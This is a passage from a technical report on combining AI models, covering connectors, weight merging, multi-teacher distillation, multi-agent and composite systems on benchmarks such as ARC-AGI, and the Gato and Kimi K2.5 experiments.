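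LLaVA, also from 2023, used a simpler connector. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested a version that joined an image encoder to a language model with a single linear layer. Training changed that layer and some small matrices added to the language model, a total of 164 million parameters out of 7 billion. The paper also tested MiniGPT-4, where training changed only 3 million parameters out of 8 billion. But MiniGPT-4 included BLIP-2's already-trained connector, so the 3 million excludes most of the parameters trained to join the image encoder to the language model.

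### Linking two language models

Two language models already accept the same kind of input, so joining them has to add something else, such as one model's knowledge to the other's skill. Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, did this with a method called CALM. A small model supplies specialist knowledge and a larger "anchor" model writes the answer. At several points, a trained map converts the small model's representation, H_A, into the format of the anchor's representation, H_B. Cross-attention then picks out what is relevant and adds it:

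new H_B = H_B + cross-attention(H_B, map(H_A))

Both models stay frozen. Both have to process every token, so running CALM takes at least as much compute as running the two models combined.

In one experiment, the researchers assigned numbers to 25,000 made-up short strings, called keys. The small model memorized the pairs, while the anchor could do arithmetic but had never seen the keys. The researchers trained the connector on examples covering only 20% of the keys, then tested the small model, the anchor and the combined model on new expressions.

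| Task | Small model | Anchor | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace keys with their numbers | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Do arithmetic with numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Do arithmetic with keys | 0.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

The joined model did well on a task that neither model could do alone, and it must have obtained most of the numbers from the small model. It did better at arithmetic with keys than with plain numbers, though the first task seems to include the second. If the small model had replaced the keys with numbers and passed them on as text, the score should have been about 0.981 × 0.737, or 72%. So the connector may have learned some arithmetic of its own, or the expressions may have differed in difficulty.

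The gains on more realistic tasks were smaller. With a small model trained on rarely used languages, CALM translated into English better than the anchor alone for 175 of 192 languages. To check whether the gain came from the connector's own parameters, the researchers replaced the small model with an untrained one, and translation improved for only 43 languages. CALM also outperformed LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the anchor, when both methods used the same data and the same number of new parameters.

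Training the anchor on all the specialist data often worked better than CALM. The retrained anchor had an average translation score of 62.1, against 60.5 for CALM, and solved 43.0% of one set of programming problems, against 32.2%. However, the extra training also caused forgetting, whereas CALM protected old skills by keeping the joined models frozen. After training on the rare languages, the anchor solved 27.1% of school mathematics problems in widely used languages, while CALM solved 33.1%.

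### Whether joining can cost less than 1% of the original training

A common doubt about joining separately trained networks is that they work too differently to be combined without a huge amount of new training. A strong version of this claim is that an English model and a Japanese model could not be turned into a translator with less than 1% of the compute used to train them, because neither could use what the other has learned.

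In CALM's experiment with keys, one model used facts that only the other had learned, which contradicts the general reason behind this claim. The connector for rare languages needed only about 5% of the small model's training text. But both of CALM's models came from Google's PaLM 2 family, which makes them easier to join than two unrelated models, and the anchor model could already translate from many of the languages.

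BLIP-2 allows a rough check of the 1% figure for networks with nothing in common. Its largest version took less than nine days to train on a machine with 16 graphics processors. In the second stage, the frozen language model processed 80,000 batches of 1,520 images, or about 6.3 billion tokens if each image came with 32 visual tokens and perhaps 20 tokens of text. Training through a frozen model with N parameters takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N, because the backward pass runs through the parameters but doesn't calculate changes to them. If the language model had originally trained on a trillion tokens, the second stage would add (4 × 6.3 billion)/(6 × 1 trillion), or about 0.4%, to its training compute. The first stage took about twice as long, which brings the total to somewhat over 1%.

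So a connector that takes little compute to train falls roughly at the 1% line, and counting the original training of the image encoder, which this estimate leaves out, would lower the share further. Some connectors take much more compute. Flamingo's trained parts had 10.2 billion parameters, and its data included over two billion captioned images. Joining models does not always require a massive effort, but none of these experiments tested the English and Japanese case. Joining them with little compute also depends on having examples that use both models at once, such as captioned images or translated sentences.

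### Merging weights by adding differences

Connecting networks keeps all their parameters, while merging their weights produces a single model the same size as each original. As explained in the theory section, merging usually works only for models that started as copies of the same base.

The simplest method is plain averaging. Task arithmetic works instead with the changes that each specialist's training made. It subtracts the base model's weights W₀ from each specialist's weights Wᵢ and adds the differences back to the base:

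W_merged = W₀ + λ Σ αᵢ(Wᵢ − W₀)

Here αᵢ sets how much each specialist contributes and λ scales the total. A simple example has a mathematics specialist, a programming specialist and a base model with only three weights, and λ and both αᵢ equal 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Mathematics specialist | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Programming specialist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
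| Sum of differences | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Task arithmetic | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain average of specialists | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

Task arithmetic keeps the first change, for mathematics, and the second, for programming, in full, while plain averaging halves both. Neither method handles the third weight well. Mathematics training lowered it from 4 to 1 and programming training raised it from 4 to 5, so task arithmetic gives 2 and averaging gives 3, and neither value suits either specialist. This conflict, called interference, can also occur when specialists change different weights, because each layer's output depends on all its weights together.

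Other methods, such as TIES, try to reduce interference. TIES discards small changes, finds the prevailing direction of change for each weight, and ignores changes in the opposite direction. In the example, it would drop the programming specialist's change to the third weight, which protects mathematics but weakens programming.

### Merged models compared with specialists and joint training

Merging often works less well with models not designed for it. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four base models, using 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each and 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Only task arithmetic gave consistent improvements. Two methods that more aggressively reshape the differences between the fine-tuned and base models' weights lowered average scores by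 2.4 and 5.4 points when used to merge all 12 versions.

The table shows average accuracy for task arithmetic. The last column adds the published differences to the scores of the best single versions.

| Base model | Base score | Best single version | All 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 50.3% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56.9% | 59.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 55.3% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
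| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.8% | 58.1% | 59.6% |

The merged model beat the best single version in three of the four families, but in those three the best version was either barely better than the base model or worse. In the one family with a clearly improved version, the merged model did not match it. Merging seems to have recovered small, scattered improvements from mostly mediocre models.

How well specialists merge also depends on how long they are trained. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged specialists saved at different stages of training. Plain averaging gave much worse results when the specialists had trained past their best point, while methods that discard some of the changes made in training worked best with specialists well past it. A specialist's own score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will merge.

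A stricter test compares merged models with a single model trained on all the specialists' data. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and programming, from base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The merged models came close to the jointly trained ones in prediction loss, and most of the benefit came from the first five or six specialists. Wang and colleagues report that merging took negligible computing time, but that figure can hardly include training the nine specialists, which together should take about as much computing as training one model on the same data. Merging saves a laboratory from retraining when it already has the specialists, but here the merged models were not clearly more capable than the jointly trained ones.

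### Distillation from several specialists

By 2026, several developers were training specialist models separately and then teaching a single model to imitate all of them. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for this approach. Reinforcement learning on several subjects at once may make conflicting changes to a model, and training on one subject after another makes the result depend on the order.

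The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It starts with a "student" model, often the one from which the specialists branched off, and repeats four steps:

1. The student writes its own answer to a question.
2. The specialist for that subject reads the answer and gives its probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.
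4. The next question may go to a different specialist.

Because the student writes the answers, it learns what to do after its own mistakes, which would not appear if it only copied perfect solutions. It also gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give only one reward for a whole answer.

In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with six specialists that had moved far from their common starting model. They measured the share of the specialists' average improvement that the student recovered:

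recovery = (student's score − starting score) / (specialists' average − starting score)

| Method | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Imitation of the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Basic multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Best weight merging (TIES) | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Full method of Liang and colleagues | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists, each in its own subject | 73.67 | 100% |

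The full method begins by averaging the weights of the starting model and all the specialists. The average is weak as a final model, but its most likely next tokens are closer to the specialists', so a student that starts from it can learn from them more easily. The student is then trained mainly on questions that a specialist can answer and the starting model cannot. A short final round of training targets subjects in which it still lags. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) likewise merges five specialists in images and text before using them as teachers.

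Liang and colleagues' student model beat the specialist in perception and came close to the other specialists without beating them. Its 97% recovery is impressive for a single model of the same size, but amounts to only about 3.5 points. The results for four of the six subjects came entirely from the company's undisclosed tests, though a separate experiment with open models gave a similar recovery of 97.5%.

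Training may not be necessary when the specialists share a base model. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates each layer of the combined model directly, choosing the weights that best reproduce the specialists' outputs on a few hundred of their own answers. The combined model was more accurate on average than any of the specialists, which is better than imitation alone would suggest. The method cannot combine models that differ in architecture or size.

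*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compares distilling specialist models into one student with training one model on all the tasks together. On four kinds of reasoning puzzle, ordinary distillation quickly approached the specialists' average score and then levelled off. Joint reinforcement learning improved more slowly but reached 47.7, about 3 points above that average. A third method reached 58.8 by using the specialists only to decide which parts of the student's own reinforcement learning to strengthen. Its student could surpass the specialists because it also learned from checked answers. The comparison did not hold total compute fixed, since the third method needed four trained specialists and joint training needed none.

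### The compute already spent on the parts

A joined model's compute budget can look small because it leaves out the training of its parts. Flamingo contains all of Chinchilla, so its total training took more than 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, even before counting the vision encoder and the connector. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each into one model. Each example has a single teacher, so only one specialist at a time has to occupy the GPUs, but the developers still had to train all twelve.

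Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with compute C, uses 3% of C to train each of twelve specialists, and uses another 2% for distillation, for a total of 1.38C. A second laboratory that already has the base model and the specialists needs only 0.02C to get the same result, a better model of the same size. That laboratory can say that the improvement took almost no training compute, but only by leaving out the compute the first laboratory used to train the base model and specialists.

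Joining models is still useful despite this objection. Reusing parts that already exist for other purposes saves compute, and many later systems can share them. Training specialists separately also lets several teams work at once, and BLIP-2 gave a language model image input without retraining it. These benefits hold even if the combined system is no better than a single model trained with the same total compute.

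The objection is stronger against the idea that joining networks could replace large training runs across the whole field. BLIP-2 improved when Li and colleagues gave it stronger frozen parts, and most of the distilled students came close to their teachers without going far beyond them, so further progress this way would need ever better parts. A fairer test would train one model on all the specialists' tasks, using as much compute as the specialists used in total. The closest comparisons here, which cover nine school and university subjects and four kinds of puzzle, do not show that separate training followed by merging or ordinary distillation would do better.

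## Tests of systems made of several models

Connecting or merging networks requires their weights, which the largest American laboratories keep private for their best models. But anyone can send text to these models and build a composite system, which combines replies from several models, or from repeated calls to one model, to do a task. This requires no further training, so parameters and training compute stay the same, but compute per answer can rise many times over. Some composite systems score far higher than any model inside them, and it is often hard to tell whether the combination or the extra compute is responsible.

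### Four common designs

In the simplest design, one model's output becomes the next model's input. Google's Socratic Models of 2022 captioned photographs this way, using a language model that could not accept images. A vision model first picked the names of places and objects that best matched the photograph. The language model wrote several captions from those names, and the vision model chose the caption that best matched the photograph. Neither model needed further training, but the language model had no information about the photograph beyond those names.

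Another design collects many answers to the same question and selects one by a vote, as with R1-Zero's 16 attempts, or with a judge. The judge, usually another language model, reads the answers and their reasoning, and can choose an answer that only one attempt reached.

A router sends each question to one model. Suppose a small model solves 70% of questions at a cost of 1 unit each, and a large model solves those and another 20% at a cost of 20 units each. A perfect router would send the large model only the questions that the small one fails, so the average cost would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 units. That is about a third of the cost of always using the large model, with the same 90% score. A router can score higher than its best model only if the other models solve questions that the best one fails.

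An orchestrator is a model that divides a task into parts, assigns them to other models or to copies of itself, and assembles the results. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to do this and calls the feature Agent Swarm.

### Whether mixing different models helps

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that arranges models in layers. Several models answer a question, and each model in the next layer reads all of those answers before writing its own. The system was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge how often a system's answers are better than a reference model's. A version made only of open models scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni.

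Several open models together beat a strong closed one on this test, but the result did not show that their variety was the reason. The same design can also combine several answers from a single model. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that doing this with one strong model beat mixing different models on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the mixed models differed in quality.

Averaging numerical estimates illustrates the trade-off. If two estimates from the best model each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/4, or 0.8. Replacing one of them with an estimate from a weaker model whose variance is 2.5 raises this to (1 + 2.5)/4, or about 0.88, even if the two models' errors are independent. If the weaker model's variance were 2, the mixed average would have a lower variance, 0.75. Variety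 therefore helps when the models are close in quality, which fits the finding in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* that mixing is beneficial in some cases.

### One agent compared with a team

An agent is a language model that works in steps, choosing an action, such as a web search, and reading the result before choosing the next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents work alone and the system simply puts their outputs together. In centralized teams, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it. In decentralized teams, the agents debate until they agree. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator, but their agents also exchange some messages directly.

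The table shows average success rates for one agent and for the best kind of team on five benchmarks.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralized |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralized |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralized |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

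On a sixth benchmark, which tests work with terminal commands, independent agents scored 35.0%, one agent 34.4% and a centralized team 27.8%. Over all the benchmarks and designs, teams did about as well as single agents, with a mean change of −0.3%. The two software benchmarks used only 20 problems for each combination of model and design, so their small differences mean little.

The large gain in company analysis may have come from dividing the work. One agent can read the news about a merger while another studies official filings and a third looks at operations, and none of them has to wait for the others. The large loss in Minecraft may have come from the fact that making an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. In a team, one agent handled the recipe and another handled the inventory,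 which every agent could already see, so only the third did any necessary work.

Independent teams did worst on the planning task, at 17.0%, and scored about a third lower than the single agent in web research. These results are weak evidence against collecting several answers, because the system joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

Kim and colleagues report giving every design the same total number of reasoning tokens, but other figures in their paper do not fit this. Centralized teams had almost the same average success rate as single agents, but their success per token was 3.1 times lower, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Teams also took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns. Where teams did worse than single agents, they therefore did so despite using more compute, and some of their gain in financial analysis may have come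 from the extra compute.

The paper also proposes a rule that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of problems. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, all from the two software benchmarks. It did not hold for office tasks, where the single agent scored well above 45% and the best team still did better. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper implies. When the analysis accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, the finding that adding agents helps less on easy tasks is no longer statistically reliable. The analysis still shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy in general.

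Mixing strong and weak models in a team brought little benefit. In a small test on web research, mixed centralized teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed decentralized teams scored 2.0 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger models in those teams.

Larger teams spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows as (n + 0.5)^1.72 for n agents, which would mean about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar number in web development, where token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both token use per agent and total token use rose. This result is based on token use, so it does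 not show that eight agents build the best software.

### Why messages between models can lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single agents and teams of agents the same total number of tokens for reasoning. The questions required several facts in sequence, and the teams included planners with workers, debaters, and independent solvers with a judge. Except at a budget of 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

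The table gives results for two open models with a budget of 500 tokens, on two sets of questions called FRAMES and MuSiQue.

| Model and questions | One agent | Best of five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters, FRAMES | 24.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters, MuSiQue | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70 billion parameters, FRAMES | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70 billion parameters, MuSiQue | 38.3% | 33.2% |

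With Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the teams beat the single agent on FRAMES by 6 points at the same nominal reasoning budget. But a single call to Gemini produced much less visible reasoning than requested, while the teams made several calls and produced more. The teams may therefore have done more reasoning than the single agent, despite the equal budgets.

Tran and Kiela explain the general result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has read and worked out, and M the messages that agents in a team derive from C and pass on. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and

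I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary can omit useful information, but it cannot add information about the answer that its source lacked. An ideal reader of the source, C, would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary, M.

Teams may still help because real models do not make perfect use of what they read. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, for example, but a reader with little time to calculate gets much more use from a message that they are 83 and 97. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses the material poorly because it is long or full of distractions. The inequality also assumes that the messages are based only on what the single agent has seen. Agents that search different sources can add new information, as the financial analysts did.

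### Land's system for ARC-AGI-2

In early February 2026, a composite system built by one independent researcher took first place on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A system gets two guesses. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes three stages:

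1. Models produce up to 29 candidate answers. For 8 they read the grids as text, for 10 they see them as an image, and for 11 they write a program. If the first few candidates agree strongly, the system skips the rest.
2. Three judges each read all the candidates with their reasoning and name a first and a second choice. They may also write a new answer.
3. A first choice earns 2 points and a second choice 1 point. The two answers with the most points become the guesses.

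The system used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidates, Gemini seven and Claude one, so most of the variety came from showing one model the puzzle in different forms. GPT-5.2 also served as all three judges. Land tried a mixed panel of judges too, but it did worse.

The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle on puzzles that ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, keeps private. GPT-5.2, the best of the three models, scored 52.9% alone at $1.90, so the system gained 20 points for about 20 times the price. Land's figure of 18.7 points compares the system with GPT-5.2 Pro, which was not part of it. Failed calls to OpenAI's servers probably inflated the system's cost. On the public puzzles, the system scored 76.1% at $19.69, about ten times the price of GPT-5.2 alone.

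The public run shows how much the judges contributed. It contained 167 test grids, since some puzzles have more than one.

| How the system chooses its guesses | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| The two most common candidates | 120 |
| Judges choose among the candidates | 127 |
| Judges may also write a new answer | 128 |
| Perfect choice among the candidates | 144 |

A simple vote would have solved 72% of the grids, so most of the advantage over GPT-5.2 probably came from making many attempts. The judges added 5 percentage points for 13% of the total cost. On one grid, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer and 8 gave another, but the judges picked the only correct candidate. They missed a correct candidate on 17 other grids, often because the examples allowed more than one rule and the judges chose the popular one.

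Some evidence suggests that the different forms mattered. Of the 130 grids for which the system produced all 29 candidates, 15 had correct answers from only one form: 2 from text, 6 from images and 7 from programs. But another attempt in a different form might have solved some of these. Land did not compare the system with 29 attempts in a single form or from a single model, because each full run cost about $2,400. Each reported score also comes from a single run.

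The lead ended about nine days after the announcement, when Google reported 84.6% for an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Deep Think is a mode that uses a great deal of compute on each problem rather than giving a single quick answer. Its earlier preview scored 45.1% and cost $77.16 per puzzle.

### The same weights on two harnesses

The software around a model, called a harness, can also improve a system's results. It manages the model's memory, tools and repeated attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Scores on this test depend on how few actions a player needs compared with people.

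ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both set-ups. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The table shows scores and the total cost of the test at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
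|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Here the better score came at a lower cost, whereas in Land's result it came at a higher one. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, because it keeps the model's earlier reasoning and the model does not have to work out the rules again at every move.

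OpenAI had already described the same effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that the set-up matters.

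OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The Standard harness removes that reasoning, so the gap between the harnesses probably reflects an ability the weights already had. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats models from different companies alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

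The model mattered at least as much as the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score by 55 points. Changing the harness added another 37 points.

### Vision from outside the weights

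A composite system can also give a model an ability it lacks entirely. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let GLM-5.2, a text-only model, use Gemini 3.8 Flash as a set of visual tools, an approach they call Vision-as-a-Tool. The task was to write code that reproduces an image as a web page, a vector drawing or a 3D object. GLM-5.2 could call Gemini to describe the whole image, locate an element, inspect a detail, check a statement about the image, or compare the target with the result of GLM-5.2's code. GLM-5.2 then revised its code and called Gemini again.

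Earlier systems that gave text models access to vision often relied on fixed captioning or object-detection programs. Here the language model chooses what visual information to request, so it can make another request for a detail that the first description left out.

The table shows how closely the results resembled the targets, as measured by a separate vision network. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

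| Model | Web pages | Drawings | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with visual tools | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.662 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0.717 | 0.722 | 0.534 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.888 | 0.852 | 0.662 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.705 |

The text-only model thus matched or beat two models with vision of their own, although the comparison is not exact because GLM-5.2 attempted a random half of the 100 cases for each task. The result does show that a model can do demanding visual work without any image training of its own. But the system still depended on image training, which Gemini 3.8 Flash had received. Yang and colleagues did not test Gemini writing the code by itself, so the results don't show whether it needed GLM-5.2.

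The tools also improved every model that already had vision. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.705 to 0.812 on 3D objects. When it could only ask Gemini free-form questions, it scored 0.748, so about 40% of the gain came from access to the second model and the rest from organizing that access into five well-defined actions. Neither version had a fixed token budget, and the version with tools kept revising after the other had stopped, so more compute may explain part of the improvement.

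### Cost, tuning and the next model

The most common objection to composite systems is that they score higher only because they use more compute. The equal-budget results of Tran and Kiela support this objection for questions that one agent can reason through. Higher spending alone does not explain Land's score, though. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 and scored only 1.3 points higher, while Land's system scored 20 points higher at ten to twenty times the price. Many different attempts with a good judge seem to have been a better use of compute than the extra effort in the Pro version. Whether the gain justifies the price depends on the value of a correct answer.

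Tuning to one benchmark is harder to rule out. Land chose the number and kinds of candidates by testing on the public puzzles. The system scored only 3 points lower on the private ones, and it reached 94.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles Land had not used in development. It is therefore not fitted to particular puzzles, though its design is specific to puzzles made of coloured grids. Writing the grids as text in a poor format could reduce performance by about 10%, and Land offers no evidence that the system would work in another field.

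A new model can also overtake a composite system within days, as Deep Think did, but the system's owner can then put the new model into the same harness. OpenAI's two settings helped Sol and then Astra. Land expects his design to score higher with stronger models, but with a smaller lead over the best of them.

The parts most likely to survive such a change may be those that leave decisions to the model. Land found that detailed instructions and fixed stages, such as first listing the objects and then finding the rule, both made the system worse on the hardest puzzles. The models followed the instructions and became less likely to find an unusual solution. This agrees with Sutton's warning about hand-built knowledge.

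The drawing task in Vision-as-a-Tool allows a direct check across three OpenAI models.

| Model | Alone | With visual tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.852 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.943 | 0.949 |

Each new model alone did better than the previous one with tools, and adding tools improved it further. The gain from tools shrank from 0.027 to 0.014 and then 0.006. Some shrinkage is unavoidable near the top of a scale, but the tools also closed a smaller share of the remaining distance to a perfect match: 18% for GPT-5.5, 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10% for Astra. Astra's result is not directly comparable with the others because it served as its own visual tool instead of using Gemini. On 3D objects, however, the older GPT-5.5 with tools scored 0.750, while Sol without them scored 0.705.

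## Experiments that combine two of the routes

Most of the experiments so far tested one route at a time, but developers usually combine them. Two routes together might achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, put several modalities and the skills of many existing agents into one network. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from February 2026, combined reinforcement learning both with images and with a team of agents. In both cases it is hard to tell which route produced which result.

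### Gato

Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 604 control tasks, along with text and images. It could chat, caption photographs, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind fit all this into one network by turning every input and output into tokens, including button presses and robot joint movements. Gato learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, and when it played a game, the tokens it predicted were its moves.

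Gato learned by imitating records of expert agents rather than by trial and error. Many of those agents had each learned a single task through reinforcement learning, so training Gato was much like distilling many specialists into one model. The compute reported for training Gato does not include the compute used to train those specialists.

Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. DeepMind also trained smaller versions, with 79 million and 364 million parameters, on the same number of tokens, and performance rose with size. DeepMind stopped at 1.2 billion parameters because a larger network would have been too slow to control a robot in real time. It expected better agents to come from more data, compute and parameters, so it did not present Gato as an alternative to scale.

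To test whether learning from one kind of data helped with another, DeepMind pretrained versions of Gato on different selections of the data, then fine-tuned them on control tasks they had not seen. The results gave little support for mixing all the data. Control data from similar tasks helped most, text and images added little, and no pretraining helped on an Atari boxing game. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework", though it noted DeepMind's hope that scaling would change this.

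### The argument over Gato

Some researchers saw Gato as an early general agent. A few years earlier, networks trained on several Atari games at once often got worse at each of them, and researchers had developed special methods to prevent this. DeepMind successfully trained Gato on hundreds of far more varied tasks using ordinary training methods.

Critics replied that the specialist agents, with a short program to choose among them, would perform the same tasks. A tenth of Gato's parameters is 120 million, more than many robot controllers need, so the network could have handled each domain with separate parameters. For a new task, a developer could fine-tune the most similar specialist instead of Gato.

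Gato's defenders pointed out that the specialists are not always available. The records may come from people, from agents that no longer exist, or from agents that relied on a simulator's exact measurements, which a real robot doesn't have. The defenders also expected more transfer between tasks in larger networks with more varied training.

An ability that no specialist had would have largely settled the argument. For example, a robot might move an object as directed by an arrow that a person had drawn on a photograph. Gato demonstrated nothing of this kind, so the critics were right about what it had shown, but this did not rule out transfer in later systems.

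*RoboCat* (2023) describes a robot agent that went somewhat further than Gato. It learns a new task from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, practises it to produce more data, and trains on that data. The paper reports that this cycle improved transfer between tasks. But all of RoboCat's tasks involve handling objects, and even Gato's critics expected transfer between similar tasks.

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) adapted a model already trained on text and images to control robots, games and software. In a simulated home, the agent picked up objects in 83% of attempts in unfamiliar scenes. It outperformed a specialist trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state, so simply bundling that specialist with other models could not have matched this result. Still, the gain may have come from the original model's training on text and images rather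 than from training on many control tasks together.

### When Kimi K2.5 received its images

Moonshot built K2.5 from Kimi K2, a text model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. K2 had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. According to the Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot took a nearly finished copy of K2, attached a vision encoder and trained the two together on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images.

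Before this, Moonshot tested when to introduce images. It trained three models on the same total numbers of text and image tokens, with images making up a tenth of the total. The first model received 10% image tokens from the start, the second 20% from halfway through, and the third 50% in the last fifth of training.

| Test | 10% images from the start | 20% from halfway | 50% in the last fifth |
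|---|---|---|---|
| Visual knowledge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Visual reasoning | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Adding images early was better on five of the six tests and practically equal on the other. When Moonshot added images late, text ability dropped at first and then recovered, so the model that received them last also had the least time to recover. These results can help a developer who has already decided to include images, but they do not show that images improve text ability, because Moonshot included no model trained on text alone.

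K2.5's training did not follow the best schedule exactly either. Its language network had already trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens of text before it received any images, although Moonshot calls K2.5 a native multimodal model.

K2.5 also beat Moonshot's earlier reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on text. It scored 87.6% against 84.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 31.5% against 23.9% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The language network was the same size, but its pretraining compute had roughly doubled. Each 15-trillion-token stage took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, with active parameters as N. The data also contained more programming material. The comparison therefore shows an improvement at a fixed parameter count, but not at fixed training compute, and it does not isolate the images' contribution.

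### Learning to use images from text

After pretraining, K2.5 could interpret images but did not naturally use tools to examine them. Developers usually correct this by fine-tuning a model on worked examples with images. Moonshot instead used only text examples, in which the model wrote and ran programs, a method it calls zero-vision fine-tuning.

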